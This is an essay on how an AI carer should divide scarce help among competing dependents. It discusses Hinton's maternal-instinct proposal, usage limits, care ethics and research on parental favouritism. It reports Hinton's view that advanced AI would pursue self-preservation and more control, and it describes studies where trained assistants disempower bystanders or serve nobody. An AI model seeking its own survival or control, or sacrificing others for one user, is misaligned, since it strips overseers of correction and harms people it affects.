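# How a caring AI should divide its help among many people who depend on it

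## One carer, many dependents and too little help

An AI system that looks after people will usually look after many of them, and some of what they need is scarce. When one person gets the nurse's visit, another has to wait. The problem is much older than AI. A bird with five chicks and one caterpillar faces it, and so does a doctor with one free bed. Biologists have studied how parents feed young that compete for food. Physicians and philosophers have long argued over triage, which means sorting people by priority when there is not enough to help everyone at once. Economists have worked out which rules of division still work when people misstate what they want.

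In all of these cases, the carer is the person, animal or AI system that divides the help. A dependent is someone who relies on the carer for help they cannot easily get elsewhere.

### Hinton's proposal

The best-known recent case for making AI a carer comes from Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on artificial neural networks. He left Google in 2023 and has since warned that AI much smarter than people may take control from them or kill them. At the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he proposed that companies reduce this danger by giving their models "maternal instincts".

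Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*, reported Hinton's argument that developers should build AI that cares about people as a mother cares about her baby. In Hinton's view, a smart enough AI agent will develop two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control, and people cannot count on dominating it. He knows of only one case in which a less intelligent party controls a more intelligent one, "a mother being controlled by her baby", and the baby manages it because the mother cares what happens to it. He added that most such AI systems would not want to lose their maternal instinct, because they would not want us to die.

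He has repeated the proposal through 2026, with shifts of emphasis. In Toronto that spring he said that developers must make AI systems care more about us than about themselves, and called the idea "the best I can do here, so far" (BetaKit, *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI*). He wanted the mother to replace the more familiar picture of AI as an executive assistant, because you can fire an assistant but "you can’t fire your mother" (Boran, 2026, *AI’s ‘maternal instinct’ reveals a narrow view of gender roles*). At a summit in New York in May he complained that hardly anyone was working on beings "that care about us" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*). In a September interview he said that a more intelligent AI whose main concern was our well-being might make us safer, but that present systems care mainly about achieving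 whatever goal people give them (Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*).

At the Starmus festival in Tenerife in October, Hinton questioned whether developers could make a protective disposition last in a system able to rewrite its own code, according to EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People*, which relied on the news agency EFE. Fourteen months earlier, he had expected most caring systems to choose to keep their instinct. There is little engineering work to settle the question. When someone asked him in November 2025 whether work on the proposal had begun, he answered "Not really". Balogh (2026) quotes this reply in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, then builds a small neural network that learns to put other people's welfare ahead of its own reward.

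### The objections

Boran calls the proposal sexist, though perhaps not in intent, because it treats care as feminine and self-sacrifice as natural to women. Boran also points out that "maternal instinct" is a doubtful idea even for human mothers. Both are fair criticisms of the wording, but they weaken the argument itself less, since it would work about as well with "parent" or "guardian" in place of "mother".

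Boran relays a more fundamental objection from the philosopher Paul Thagard, who argues that human caring depends on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms that computers lack. In his view, a machine can at best simulate caring, and the simulation may fail when incentives change. Hinton could reply that he only needs the machine to have a lasting disposition to care, whatever it is made of. But someone would still have to show that the disposition lasts, and Hinton himself sounded unsure about that in Tenerife.

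Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime AI sceptic, denies that language models are beings anyone could raise. He wrote, in a rebuttal that Lichtenberg quotes, that researchers who build them are creating "interactive fiction", and that a model that predicts the words of actual beings is not itself a being. If Marcus is right, talk of an AI mother is confused. Help would still have to be divided, though, since even a booking program with no inner life gives the last appointment to one patient and turns another away.

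Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, has publicly disagreed with Hinton's framing and asked for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. The University of Toronto's *How should we live with AI?* recounts a Toronto event where the two shared a stage. Hinton described a "maternal AI" that would protect people against systems that do not care about them, and Li stressed that people share the responsibility for how AI turns out. Li's objection bears on how an AI should divide its help because adults, unlike babies, can offer to wait, turn help down, or agree among themselves who should go first. They can also exaggerate how much they need help.

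None of these objections concerns the number of babies. Hinton sometimes uses the plural ("we’ll be its babies", he said in August 2025, according to American University's *Hinton and AI*), but his model is one mother with one baby, and it works partly for that reason. A mother with one crying baby only has to find out what is wrong, but if two are crying and she has one pair of hands, she must also decide which to leave crying. A widely used AI system can have millions of dependents at once. Hinton likes the fact that nobody can fire a mother, but that is less attractive to a dependent who keeps coming second, because that person has nowhere else to go.

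### What is scarce for an AI

An AI system has a large advantage over a mother because its operator can run many copies of it at once. With enough computing power, a long conversation with one lonely person at three in the morning takes no attention away from anyone else. Much of what siblings fight over, such as whom a parent listens to and whose homework gets checked, then need not cause conflict among the people who depend on an AI.

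Computing power can run short at busy hours. When more requests arrive than the machines can handle, some people wait or get less, and the servers' scheduling software has to serve some people before others. Adding machines would ease the shortage, but it would cost money.

Buying more machines does not ease other shortages, such as those of nurses' hours, hospital beds and surgeons' appointments. If an AI system assigns these things, a thousand copies of it have no more to give out than one copy. Copying can even increase competition for them. If every patient has a tireless AI advocate to contact a clinic with one free slot, the clinic will receive more requests for that slot, with better arguments.

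AI can increase the supply of help somewhat. If it takes over the paperwork that fills a third of a nurse's shift, nurses have more time for patients, and a good AI scheduler will find openings that an overworked receptionist misses. But the larger supply still has to go to some people rather than others.

### How companies ration AI help now

AI companies ration access to their models by price and by usage limits. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ* promises free users unlimited everyday text messages, subject to safeguards against abuse, with separate limits on tools such as image creation. So, at least according to this policy, running many copies of the model has already ended the shortage of attention for ordinary conversation. OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Plus?* lists higher limits and priority access when traffic is high, for $20 a month.

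Subscribers who pay more also get more time. Under the limits OpenAI announced on 9 September 2026, a Plus subscriber gets up to 3 hours a day of voice conversation with GPT-Live-1. A subscriber who pays $100 a month gets up to 15 hours, and one who pays $200 has no limit. The limits on some other models are much tighter. On OpenAI's Business plan, a standard seat gets 15 messages a month to the Pro models, and a premium seat gets 50 a week.

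Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, works in much the same way. Its help pages describe a usage limit as a "conversation budget", and its paid plans have one limit that resets every five hours and another that resets every week. In late 2025 Anthropic sold five times the session usage of its Pro plan for $100 a month and twenty times for $200, so doubling the price bought four times the usage. Subscribers who run out can continue at pay-as-you-go prices (*Manage usage credits for paid Claude plans*). In *About Claude's Pro Plan Usage*, Anthropic also reserved the right to add further caps "to manage capacity and ensure fair access to all users", but the page did not define fair access.

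A shortage at peak hours in March 2026 gives some idea of who loses out. Anthropic made its five-hour limits run down faster on weekdays between 5 and 11 a.m. Pacific time. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that, according to an employee, about 7% of users would hit limits they would not have hit before, but only around 2% of those on the twenty-times plan would. Anthropic ended the reduction for its programming tool, Claude Code, on 6 May, according to TokenKarma's *Peak Hours and Usage Limits* (2026).

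These published limits don't depend on why a person wants help. Someone polishing a wedding toast and someone trying to understand a parent's discharge letter get the same allowance if they are on the same plan. The person with the discharge letter may run out sooner, because long conversations use up more of Anthropic's allowance, and how far OpenAI's allowance goes in its tools for longer tasks also depends on the task. What people are willing to pay partly reflects how much the help matters to them, but it also reflects how much money they have. This arrangement is reasonable and predictable for a software subscription, but it would be a strange way to allocate nurses' hours.

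### Need, demand and benefit

A carer that divides help by something other than price has to consider the people themselves. When people talk about who "needs" help, they ordinarily mix up need, demand and benefit. Need, strictly, is how badly off a person is, or will be, without help. Demand is what the person asks for, and how insistently. Benefit is how much better off a given amount of help would make them.

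Need and demand come apart all the time. A widower who has barely eaten since the funeral tells the caller that he is fine and not to bother. His need is great and his demand is close to nothing. A man with a parking fine sends forty messages about it before lunch, and very little hangs on the answer. (Loud people are sometimes in real trouble, of course. Somebody who shouts from the window of a burning house has a great need, makes a loud demand and would benefit enormously.)

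Need and benefit are harder to tell apart, because a carer who sees someone in a bad way naturally assumes that help will do them good. A patient in the last days of an illness that no treatment can slow might be as badly off as anyone on her ward, yet an intensive-care bed would do almost nothing for her. An hour of company might do her a good deal of good, so the benefit depends on the kind of help the carer can offer. Her neighbour at home might live comfortably but never have claimed a pension supplement she is owed. An hour's help with the form would bring the neighbour several hundred pounds a year, a large benefit for someone with little need.

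The words "or will be" in the definition of need also matter. A diabetic man who feels well on Monday but has only enough insulin to last until Thursday has a serious need that any measure of how he is doing today would miss.

### Ten hours of home help

In a simple example, an AI system has 10 hours of home help to assign this week among four people. Each person has a welfare score that represents how well their week will go without help, so a lower score means greater need. Each hour of help adds a fixed number of points, up to 4 hours per person, and any help beyond that adds nothing.

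| Person | Welfare without help | Points gained per hour | Hours requested | Most hours the person can use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Ben | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Chloe | 4 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Dev | 7 | 1 | 10, loudly | 4 |

The four people ask for 19 hours in total, and the carer has 10. Dev can use only 4 of the hours he asks for, but cutting the other 6 still leaves requests for 13. Ana is the worst off, and Ben gains the most from each hour. Dev is the best off and the most insistent. Chloe is easy to overlook because she asks for only a quarter of the hours she could use. She is worse off than Ben and gains more per hour than Ana, but a carer that went by requests alone would think a single hour nearly satisfied her.

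The table makes the carer's decision easier than it would be in real life. It assumes that a point of welfare means as much in Ana's life as in Ben's, which philosophers and economists have long disputed. It also gives the welfare scores and the gains, which a real carer would have to estimate, often from little more than what Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev choose to say.

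## Whether caring about people settles how to divide help

An AI that cared about Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev would want all four of them to have a good week. It is tempting to think that this is enough, and that an AI built on Hinton's model would share out the ten hours of home help sensibly because it cares. Written out, the argument runs:

- The AI cares about each person who depends on it.
- Caring about a person means wanting that person's good.
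- So the AI will divide its help among them well.

Suppose the AI really does care about people, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee. The account of caring is reasonable, but it doesn't settle how to divide help. An AI that cares about Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev wants each of them to have the four hours of help they can use. That would take sixteen hours, and the AI has ten. Caring about each person doesn't determine who should get less.

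Two AIs could care about all four people equally and still disagree about how to divide the hours. One might give Ana her full four hours because she is the worst off. The other might give four hours each to Ben and Chloe, who gain the most from an hour, and the last two to Dev, leaving Ana with nothing. The second AI may want Ana's good just as much as the first does, while also wanting the good of people whom an hour helps more.

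The political philosopher John Rawls described this problem in *A Theory of Justice* (1999): "Benevolence is at sea as long as its many loves are in opposition". He called love and benevolence second-order notions, because they aim to further a good that someone else already has. Ana's good, such as warm meals and a clean flat, comes first, and the carer's love adds a wish that she should get it. When Ana's good clashes with Ben's, love provides no principle for choosing between them. Rawls also imagined a vote in which everybody votes for whatever everybody else wants. Such a vote would settle nothing, because nobody would be voting for a wish of their own that the others could support.

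A utilitarian would say that the carer should imagine living each person's life in turn, add up the satisfactions and pains, and choose the division with the best total. Rawls objected that this treats many people as if they were one large person. Whether or not he was right, adding everything up is an extra premise, and a carer could love all four people and still reject it. Rawls also considered Thomas Nagel's idea of a benevolent person who chooses principles knowing that they are about to split into every member of society. He found it still unclear what such a person would decide, though he thought they would be more likely to choose Rawls's principles of justice than the utilitarian sum.

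People sometimes use "caring" in a sense that includes fairness. We would hardly call a mother caring if she fed one child and let the other go hungry. But if the opening premise uses the word this way, it assumes much more than it seemed to, and whoever builds the AI has to build in the fairness. Rousse (2026) argues in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* that caring is morally neutral in itself, since drug cartels care about their operations much as Médecins Sans Frontières cares about its own. On this view, ethical care needs further constraints that keep what matters to one person answerable to the claims of others.

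Lawyers found the same gap with trustees and company directors, who owe loyalty to several people at once. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023) explains that the duty of loyalty can include a separate duty of impartiality where those people's interests may conflict. The duty of impartiality forbids favouritism and self-interest but leaves a good deal of discretion, so directors may still make decisions that affect some classes of shareholders more than others.

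Caring about people rules out some bad ways of dividing help but leaves a great many others open. An AI that wants each person's good will not leave an hour unused while somebody could use it, or give Dev a fifth hour that does nothing for him. It also has a reason to find out how Ana is really doing.

### A network that learned to bring water

Balogh's experiments take up Hinton's proposal directly and show, in a small simulated world, how a well-trained carer can go wrong when a second person asks for help. A few people, Anna and Béla at first and later Cili and Dani, sometimes get thirsty. At each step a request for water arrives with probability one half, and someone has to serve it within two steps. The water may be clean or poisoned. The network, which Balogh calls the child, can give water to someone, replace the water, or work on its own task for a reward. It can also do a faster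 version of that task, which earns one more point but uses up the time left for serving the request. Bringing clean water to the right person earns it 3 points of thanks.

A "mother" network teaches the child how acceptable each action is, on a scale from 0 to 1, and then leaves. Poisoning anyone scores 0, letting a request expire scores 0.2, and doing no harm scores 1. The score also accounts for harm that an action makes unavoidable later. Suppose Anna has asked for water, the water is poisoned and two steps remain. If the child spends one step on its own task, it harms nobody yet, but on the last step it can only poison Anna or let her go thirsty, so the task scores 0.2. Replacing the water scores 1 because the child can still serve her on the next step.

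A veto limits the child to actions that score at least one half, or to the highest-scoring actions if none score that high. The child then chooses among the remaining actions by its own reward. A fixed penalty for causing harm would be weaker, since a large enough reward would outweigh it. With the veto in place, Balogh raised the reward for the child's own task from 2 to 60, and harm stayed at the level that no policy could have avoided.

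If an action affects several people, the child uses the lowest score among them, so an action that suits three people and poisons a fourth gets a 0.

The child sorts every action into one of 27 roles, with four or five roles for each of six kinds of situation. The role depends on whether someone is waiting, how much time is left, whether the water is clean, and how the action relates to the person who asked. "Give clean water to the requester with one step left" is the same role whoever the requester is. An earlier version that learned the names "Anna" and "Béla" failed with Cili in a quarter to a third of cases. Because the roles ignore names, scores learned with two people carry over to any number. Balogh checked these scores in worlds of up to 128 people, over 144,646 combinations of situation and action, and found no unsafe action that the veto would let through.

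In all of these worlds, though, only one person asks at a time, and the water never runs out. The rule about the lowest score protects bystanders from poison, but it is never tested on a case with two thirsty people.

Balogh then built two extensions in which the old scores were bound to fail. In one, two people can ask at once, but the old roles represent only one of them. With clean water and two steps left, the old scores allow the child to spend a step on its own work, since the remaining step is enough to serve the one person it can see, though not both people. In the other extension, the supply holds only one or two doses, and the roles don't include how many remain, so the child may give the last dose to somebody who never asked. The table counts the unsafe actions that the old scores allow, meaning actions that the veto lets through even though another choice would guarantee less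 harm.

| Extension | 2 people | 3 people | 4 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people can ask at once | 8 | 36 | 96 |
| Limited stock (one dose or two) | 4 | 12 | 24 |

The counts grow partly because a world with more people contains more situations. They also include what the veto allows, which is more than the child would do. At least one of the best actions stayed available in every situation, but the child picks among the allowed actions by its own reward, so nothing reliably steers it to one of the best.

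Better roles would fix these errors. Balogh calculates that 31 or 32 roles would be enough for two requests, and 36 or 37 for the limited stock. But better roles would not help with the hardest case, which follows from the rules of the first extension. Anna and Béla are both waiting, the water is clean, and one step is left. If the child serves one of them, the other's request expires. The rules score any expiry at 0.2, so serving one person scores the same as serving nobody. No action reaches one half, so the veto allows every action that ties for the highest score, including serving nobody. A child that earns more than 3 points from its own task will therefore serve neither of them.

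The same thing happens to any carer that cannot save everybody and judges its actions only by how the worst-off person fares. It needs a further instruction about how to divide its help, such as "then help as many of the others as you can".

The world tested has only five kinds of action, which limits what anyone can conclude from it. The counts don't measure how often a real system would err, because Balogh designed the extensions to break the scores. People also supplied the roles and the list of harms. A large language model has read a great deal about queues and quarrels over food, and would probably notice a second thirsty person. But a single counterexample is enough to show that good behaviour towards one person at a time, even when someone has proved it correct, does not automatically carry over to people who compete.

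The blindness in the first extension also resembles how chatbots ordinarily work, since they talk to each user in a separate conversation. If the copy helping Anna get a clinic appointment can't see the copy helping Béla, it is in much the same position as a child that sees only one of two requesters.

Balogh proves that if a learner's objective and inputs do not depend on what happens to the recipient, it learns the same behaviour whatever counts as harm. Balogh also inverted every harm label and got an identical training run. The same reasoning may apply to dividing help. If nothing in an AI's training depends on how it splits help between people who compete for it, the training gives it no reason to split help well.

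### Particular relationships and impartial concern

So far the carer has counted Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev equally but lacked a rule for choosing among them. Some philosophers doubt that care starts from equal concern. Care ethics grew out of Carol Gilligan's criticism of moral theories centred on justice. *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (2026) describes it as basing moral judgement on attention to concrete relationships and needs rather than on abstract universal rules. Someone with impartial concern, by contrast, gives a stranger's hunger the same weight as a friend's.

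Nel Noddings took the particular relationship furthest. Her book *Caring* (1984) starts from an encounter between one person who cares and one who receives care. She denied that she was obliged to care for starving children in distant countries, because she could not complete that caring without abandoning people to whom she already had obligations. (In later work she gave concern for distant people a larger place.)

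This limit helps a human narrow down whom to help, since nobody meets more than a few people in a day. It does little to narrow the choice for an AI system with millions of users, all of whom are equally near. It does exclude people who never open the app, some of whom may be in the worst trouble. The widower who tells callers that he is fine would hardly count as someone the system has encountered.

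Care ethicists are more convincing when they explain how a carer learns what somebody needs. A carer who knows the widower notices that he has stopped mentioning his dinner. The political theorist Joan Tronto treats care as a practice that a carer can do badly, and her account includes checking afterwards whether the help was adequate and what new needs have come up. *The Capacity to Care* (2026) stresses that good intentions are not enough for that. Tronto later added a phase she calls "caring with", in which those who give and receive care decide together what is needed and how to provide it.

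This comes closer than anything in Noddings to an answer about how to divide help. It also fits Fei-Fei Li's call for AI that preserves people's agency. Ana and Ben might agree that Ana goes first this week. Still, a group that cannot agree needs some way to decide, and people who are too ill or too shy to take part may lose out whichever method it chooses.

Eva Feder Kittay, a philosopher whose daughter has severe disabilities, argued in *Love's Labor* (1999) that people who look after dependents become vulnerable themselves, and that society owes them support. An AI that assigns home help to four clients should then also consider the people who look after them. If Ana's sister has been nursing her every night, an hour of help for Ana also gives the sister an hour's sleep, a benefit that a table of the four clients' welfare scores would not include.

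### Whether an AI may have favourites

Most people think that parents are allowed to do more for their own children than for other people's. Philosophers have offered several reasons for this. A close relationship may be valuable in itself and impossible without some favouritism. Parents take on responsibility for a child, who then relies on them in particular. They usually know the child best. Parents also have their own lives, which would be much worse if they had to treat every child in the world alike.

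The closest anyone has come to building the relationship ground into an AI is a design by Cochinescu (2026), in *Love for Believable AI*. It starts from a conjecture that "a system that cannot prefer cannot matter": if a chatbot treats everybody identically, no user will feel that they mean anything to it. In the design, every user gets a guaranteed floor of service. Above the floor is a limited surplus of longer replies, extra recall of past conversations and unprompted messages, which the system divides according to a weight for each relationship:

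weight = trust × (1 − e^(−turns/12))

Trust runs from 0 to 1, and "turns" counts the user's contributions so far. In Cochinescu's example, user A has 40 turns and a trust score of 0.8, for a weight of about 0.77. User B is new, with 4 turns and a trust score of 0.1, for a weight of about 0.03. A third member of the pool has a weight of 0.25. A therefore gets nearly three quarters of the surplus, and B gets roughly the floor.

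The floor is a sensible protection, and the design also calls for capping the surplus and telling users about it. But the formula does not include need. Trust rises by at most 0.04 per turn and never falls. Most of that increase depends on the length of the user's message, up to 30 tokens (short chunks of text), and the rest depends on whether the user mentions something they have discussed before. Dev, who sends message after message, would build up a strong claim on the surplus, while a frightened newcomer who types four words would have almost none. Cochinescu tested the mechanism on constructed relationships, without human subjects, so there is no evidence yet that people would feel loved by it. Even if they did, the comfort of being a favourite would have to be weighed against what the newcomer loses.

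Responsibility is a more applicable ground, although the responsibility is the company's. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that a developer takes on duties of loyalty, care, good faith and candour when it designs an assistant that presents itself as acting for the user, keeps control over how it works, and invites the user to rely on it. A general-purpose assistant that somebody has used for months and trusted with personal matters already meets these conditions. The duties are the same for every such user, but they demand more where people rely on the system more heavily, as they do with a companion. That could justify extra protection for someone who has no other source of help. It doesn't generally permit favouritism, because the developer has implicitly promised the same thing to everyone. Lange does not resolve conflicts between users who cannot all be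 served, leaving them for later work.

Knowing a person well is also some reason to favor them. An assistant that has followed Ben's recovery for a year may do more for him in an hour than it could do for a stranger. But this reason depends on how much the help benefits him, and it weakens if the assistant can pass its notes to another copy, which no parent can do with eighteen years of memories. Nobody has shown that an AI system has a life of its own that impartiality would spoil.

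The comparison with parents also helps little for a simpler reason. The usual grounds for parental favouritism are reasons for a mother to put her own children ahead of other people's, and they give her no basis for choosing among her own. The people who depend on one AI system are like siblings, so even an AI with all of a parent's reasons for partiality would still have to work out how to divide its help among them.

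### One carer for each community

If one carer cannot love everybody without confusion, perhaps there should be many carers. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former minister for digital affairs, and Caroline Green, a care researcher at Oxford, propose this in the Institute for Ethics in AI's *6-Pack of Care* (2025), building on Tronto. They call each AI carer a *kami*, a Shinto word that can mean a spirit that watches over one patch of land. A kami would look after the relationships within a single community and have no ambitions beyond it. If the community healed or broke up, people could switch the kami off "with no regret". Tang prefers a federation of such stewards to a single superintelligent "supreme gardener" that does not know when to stop.

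Dedicate, a small chatbot for family carers in England, gives some idea of what they mean. It answers from material supplied by support organisations and declines questions outside its area. When Tang asked it what equipment to bring to a podcast, it said it didn't know.

Local carers can learn what a particular community cares about, and a mistake by one of them does not reach everybody. But a community is still a group of people, so the carer of a village with one district nurse has to divide the nurse's hours just as a global carer would. Villages also share resources. Green tells of a person who fell at home and whose helper asked an AI system what to do. It told the helper to call an ambulance, but none was available. A kami devoted to that village could not have supplied one. If the next village had a kami too, both would have been asking for the same ambulance, and the conflict would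 have been between two carers instead of within one.

In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied how an assistant that works for only one person affects others. They trained simulated assistants to help a user on five-by-five grids, where the user and a bystander each tried to reach goals among walls and boxes. They then measured how much the bystander's actions affected where the bystander could end up. Compared with an assistant that acted at random, the trained assistant reduced this influence in 27% to 96% of layouts, depending on which of eight combinations of abilities and objectives they tested.

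It did so without hostility. In one layout, the bystander started out trapped in a corner behind a box. The assistant could have moved the box but never did, because the user had no reason to go to that corner. The 96% figure came from assistants that could freeze the bystander for a few steps and that pursued the goal they inferred the user had. The figure was 27% for assistants that had the same abilities but aimed to keep the user's options open. So the choice of objective matters a great deal, and loyalty to a single user need not always harm others so much.

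Yang and colleagues also tried an assistant that valued the two people's influence equally. In the 106 layouts where the ordinary assistant had harmed the bystander, the new one increased the bystander's influence in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. The researchers note that there is "no ground truth as to who to prioritize", so the problem of dividing help returned as soon as the assistant had two people to consider. The bystander had no assistant of their own, so the experiment does not show what two rival carers would do. They might check each other, as opposing lawyers do, or the community with the more capable carer might win more often.

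Tang and Green do take this seriously in their programme. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Civic AI and the 6-Pack of Care* presents all six of its principles as answers to the problem of coordinating agents with different perspectives. The last principle, symbiosis, includes "enoughness", a willingness to stop once a community has enough. That would free up help in good times, but it would do less on a night when both villages need the ambulance. *Civic AI* also mentions "strategy-proof tools" for settings with several agents, meaning rules under which nobody can gain by misreporting, but it does not name one.

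### Care that builds independence

A carer can also change how much help people will need later. Rousse, drawing on the psychologist Alison Gopnik and the writer Brian Christian, holds that a good caregiver supports the other person's growing ability to run their own life and does not aim at a fixed outcome. Tang similarly points out that a competent teacher does not do the pupil's homework. Too much help risks what the computer scientist Stuart Russell calls enfeeblement, in which people leave so much to machines that they can no longer manage without them. Rousse thinks people could lose more than skills, because those who never have to work out what matters to them may stop caring about much at all.

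This view affects who gets help. Suppose the carer spends an hour a week on shopping that Chloe could learn to order for herself. Teaching her takes three hours this week, so the others lose two hours now but gain one every week afterwards. They have regained the lost time by the end of the third week and are ahead from the fourth. A carer that looked only at this week's welfare scores would never teach her. The view also makes help depend less on what people ask for, since a caregiver who has someone's long-term good in mind will sometimes refuse their request.

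But a carer should not rank people by how independent it could make them. The quickest learners are often people who were already managing fairly well, like Dev, while someone with advanced dementia will need more help next year whatever anyone does. Kittay's work is an objection to such a ranking, because she insists that some people will always depend on others and that this does not weaken their claim to care. For them, good help may mean helping them keep a little choice over the day, such as when to get up and who comes to the door.

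An overstretched carer also has a motive to abuse the idea that managing alone will be good for someone. When five people need help and there is only enough for four, it is convenient to believe this about the fifth. Any AI that withholds help for this reason ought to check later whether the person did learn to manage.

Green reports that people who use and provide home care have a related worry. Once an AI system is in the house, somebody may decide that a human caregiver needs to come only once a day instead of twice. The saved visit could go to a neighbour who needs it badly. But it could also have been the client's only conversation with another person that afternoon, and an AI that counts its own company as a full replacement would record no loss.

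## What parents do with several children

Parents divide food, time and affection among their children, and researchers have studied how they do it for decades. Psychologists call it parental differential treatment when a parent behaves differently towards children in the same family, for example by praising one more often or scolding another more harshly. *The Impact of Differential Parenting* cites studies that found it in 65% of families in the United States and 63.3% in Belgium.

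Treating children differently can be sensible. A father might spend the evening with his toddler because the child has a fever, or with his eldest because he likes that child best. Counting the hours he spends with each child would not distinguish these cases. *Parental Differential Warmth Hostility and Sibling Differences in Internalizing and Externalizing Behavior* uses "favoritism" only for treatment that reflects a preference for one child.

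### What "equal" can mean

Parents who say they treat their children equally might have any of three standards in mind. Equal treatment means giving each child the same amount of help. Equal outcomes means the children end up equally well off. Equal concern means giving each child's good the same weight when deciding, which may require very unequal help if one child is ill.

Equal treatment gives Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev two and a half each of the ten hours of home help. Ana's welfare score rises from 2 to 4.5 and Ben's from 5 to 12.5, so the gap between them grows from 3 points to 8. Equal outcomes are impossible, because Ana can't get above 6 even with all the help she can use, and Dev has 7 with none. Equal concern doesn't determine how to divide the hours, since a carer who counts all four equally might still give Ana four hours or none.

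Economists add the aim of getting the largest total return. Berry, Dizon-Ross and Jagnani (2019), in *Not Playing Favorites*, distinguish parents who want to maximise the household's total earnings from parents who want their children to earn similar amounts. In Gary Becker's well-known theory of the family, parents pursue both aims by spending more on the abler child's education and later giving the other child more money to make up for it.

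Treating children equally sometimes produces the largest total benefit. Hertwig, Davis and Sulloway (2002), in *Parental Investment*, retell an example from the psychologists Martin Daly and Margo Wilson. A mother has two pieces of food for two children with equal prospects. The first piece a child eats improves its prospects by 4 units, and the second by only 3. Giving each child one piece yields 8 units, while giving both to one child yields 7. So a mother who wanted only the largest total benefit would split the food equally.

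The example depends on the children being alike and on there being enough to make each share worthwhile. Davis had earlier simulated western bluebirds feeding their chicks under various rules. The parents did best by sharing food equally when it was plentiful, but by giving most or all of it to one chick when it was extremely scarce.

Human parents in rich countries seldom face anything so grim. Hertwig and colleagues suggest that many of them split whatever they have more or less equally among their children, a simple rule the researchers call the equity heuristic. The rule takes little calculation and is easy to defend to a child who complains, but it is harder to apply than it sounds. Hertwig and colleagues ask whether spending two hours up with a baby, over three wakings in one night, equals taking an older child to a two-hour film.

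### Which children parents favour

The largest recent analysis of which children their parents treat better, by Alexander Jensen and McKell Jorgensen-Wells, appeared in *Psychological Bulletin* in 2025. They combined 2,170 effect sizes, which are standardised measures of how strongly two things are related (Dolan, 2025, *Parents tend to favor daughters and conscientious children, new research finds*). The data came from 36 independent samples totalling 19,469 people, mostly in the United States and Western Europe. Every study compared siblings within the same family.

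Responsible, organised children got slightly better treatment, mainly more affection and less conflict. Agreeable children did too, though the effect was smaller, and they received no more money or other resources than their siblings. "Children who are easier to parent are likely favored", Jensen told Dolan. Other personality traits, such as neuroticism and extraversion, made no consistent difference.

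Parents of both sexes reported treating daughters slightly better than sons, but children reported no such difference. Reynolds (2025), in *What makes a 'favourite' child?*, adds that the preference for daughters was strongest in the United States. It is unclear whose reports are more accurate. Parents may notice a preference that they manage to hide, or they may describe an easier relationship with a daughter as favouring her.

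Birth order mattered less than families tend to think. According to the university's press release, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Decoding Favoritism*, younger siblings generally get more favourable treatment. But Dolan and Reynolds both report that this advantage disappeared once the researchers accounted for other factors. Parents did give older siblings more freedom, which might just be a sensible response to their age.

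All of these effects are small and describe averages, so they would not let anyone pick out the favourite in a particular family. Jensen also warned that 19,000 people from many unrepresentative samples are still an unrepresentative sample.

People disagree about who is the favourite even when they see the same behaviour. In a study of twins that Hertwig and colleagues describe, each twin had a randomly assigned observer who rated how the mother treated that twin. The observers' ratings were remarkably consistent, yet each observer came to identify with "their" twin and thought the mother preferred the other one. Steffgen, Otterpohl and colleagues (2025), in *They always disfavor me!*, asked 201 pairs of siblings in Germany about their mothers and each other, and the siblings' answers had little in common.

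Parents tend to see their own behaviour as fairer than their children do. If a company wants to know whether its AI has favourites, records of who asked for help, who got it and how long they waited would therefore be better evidence than what users feel or what the AI says about itself.

### Whether favouritism does harm

Children whose parents treat them worse than their siblings tend to have more problems. *Parental differential treatment of siblings linked with internalizing and externalizing behavior*, a meta-analysis of data on 26,451 children and adolescents, connects unequal treatment with internalizing problems, such as anxiety and low mood, and externalizing problems, such as aggression and breaking rules. Maravilla, Lyding and colleagues (2026) report in *Parental differential treatment and symptoms of child psychopathology* that the link is more consistent for externalizing problems.

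Favouritism can continue long after the children have left home. J. Jill Suitor, a sociologist at Purdue University, recruited mothers for what became the largest study to follow families and their favourites over time. Information for Practice's *Do Parents Have Favorite Children?* (2025) reports that a relative had warned her that nobody would answer her questions, because "Good parents don't do that". Suitor also worked on a Cornell University study that linked perceived favouritism by mothers with depression in their adult children, according to Scientific American's *When Mom Has Favorites*.

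None of this proves that favouritism caused the problems. A depressed person may remember slights more readily than a cheerful one. A child who hits people will also be scolded more than a sister who does not, so the bad behaviour may come before the unequal treatment. Researchers cannot settle the question with an experiment, because they would have to tell randomly chosen mothers to prefer one of their children.

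Studying twins partly gets round this problem. Identical twins share all their genes, and fraternal twins share about half on average. If parents treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins, the children's inherited traits probably prompt some of that treatment. Maravilla and colleagues studied 632 pairs of twins aged about seven and a half. They filmed a parent, nearly always the mother, sitting between the twins at the kitchen table and teaching them a card game.

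Children's inherited traits accounted for about half of the variation in how intrusive the parent was. For hostility, they accounted for about a third of the variation among girls but only 6% among boys. So children unintentionally bring some of their treatment on themselves. Parents could still cause a good deal of harm, and parents and children probably influence each other. A stronger test would be to follow identical twins for years and check whether the twin whom the parents treated worse later did worse.

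It isn't clear that the favourite benefits, either. Maravilla and colleagues measured how differently parents treated their twins, regardless of which twin was favoured. Symptoms were more common where fathers' affection differed more and where fathers showed more partiality. *The Impact of Differential Parenting* likewise reports poorer mental health among both favoured and disfavoured children. If this holds up, a parent who takes an hour from one child to give to a favourite may make both worse off.

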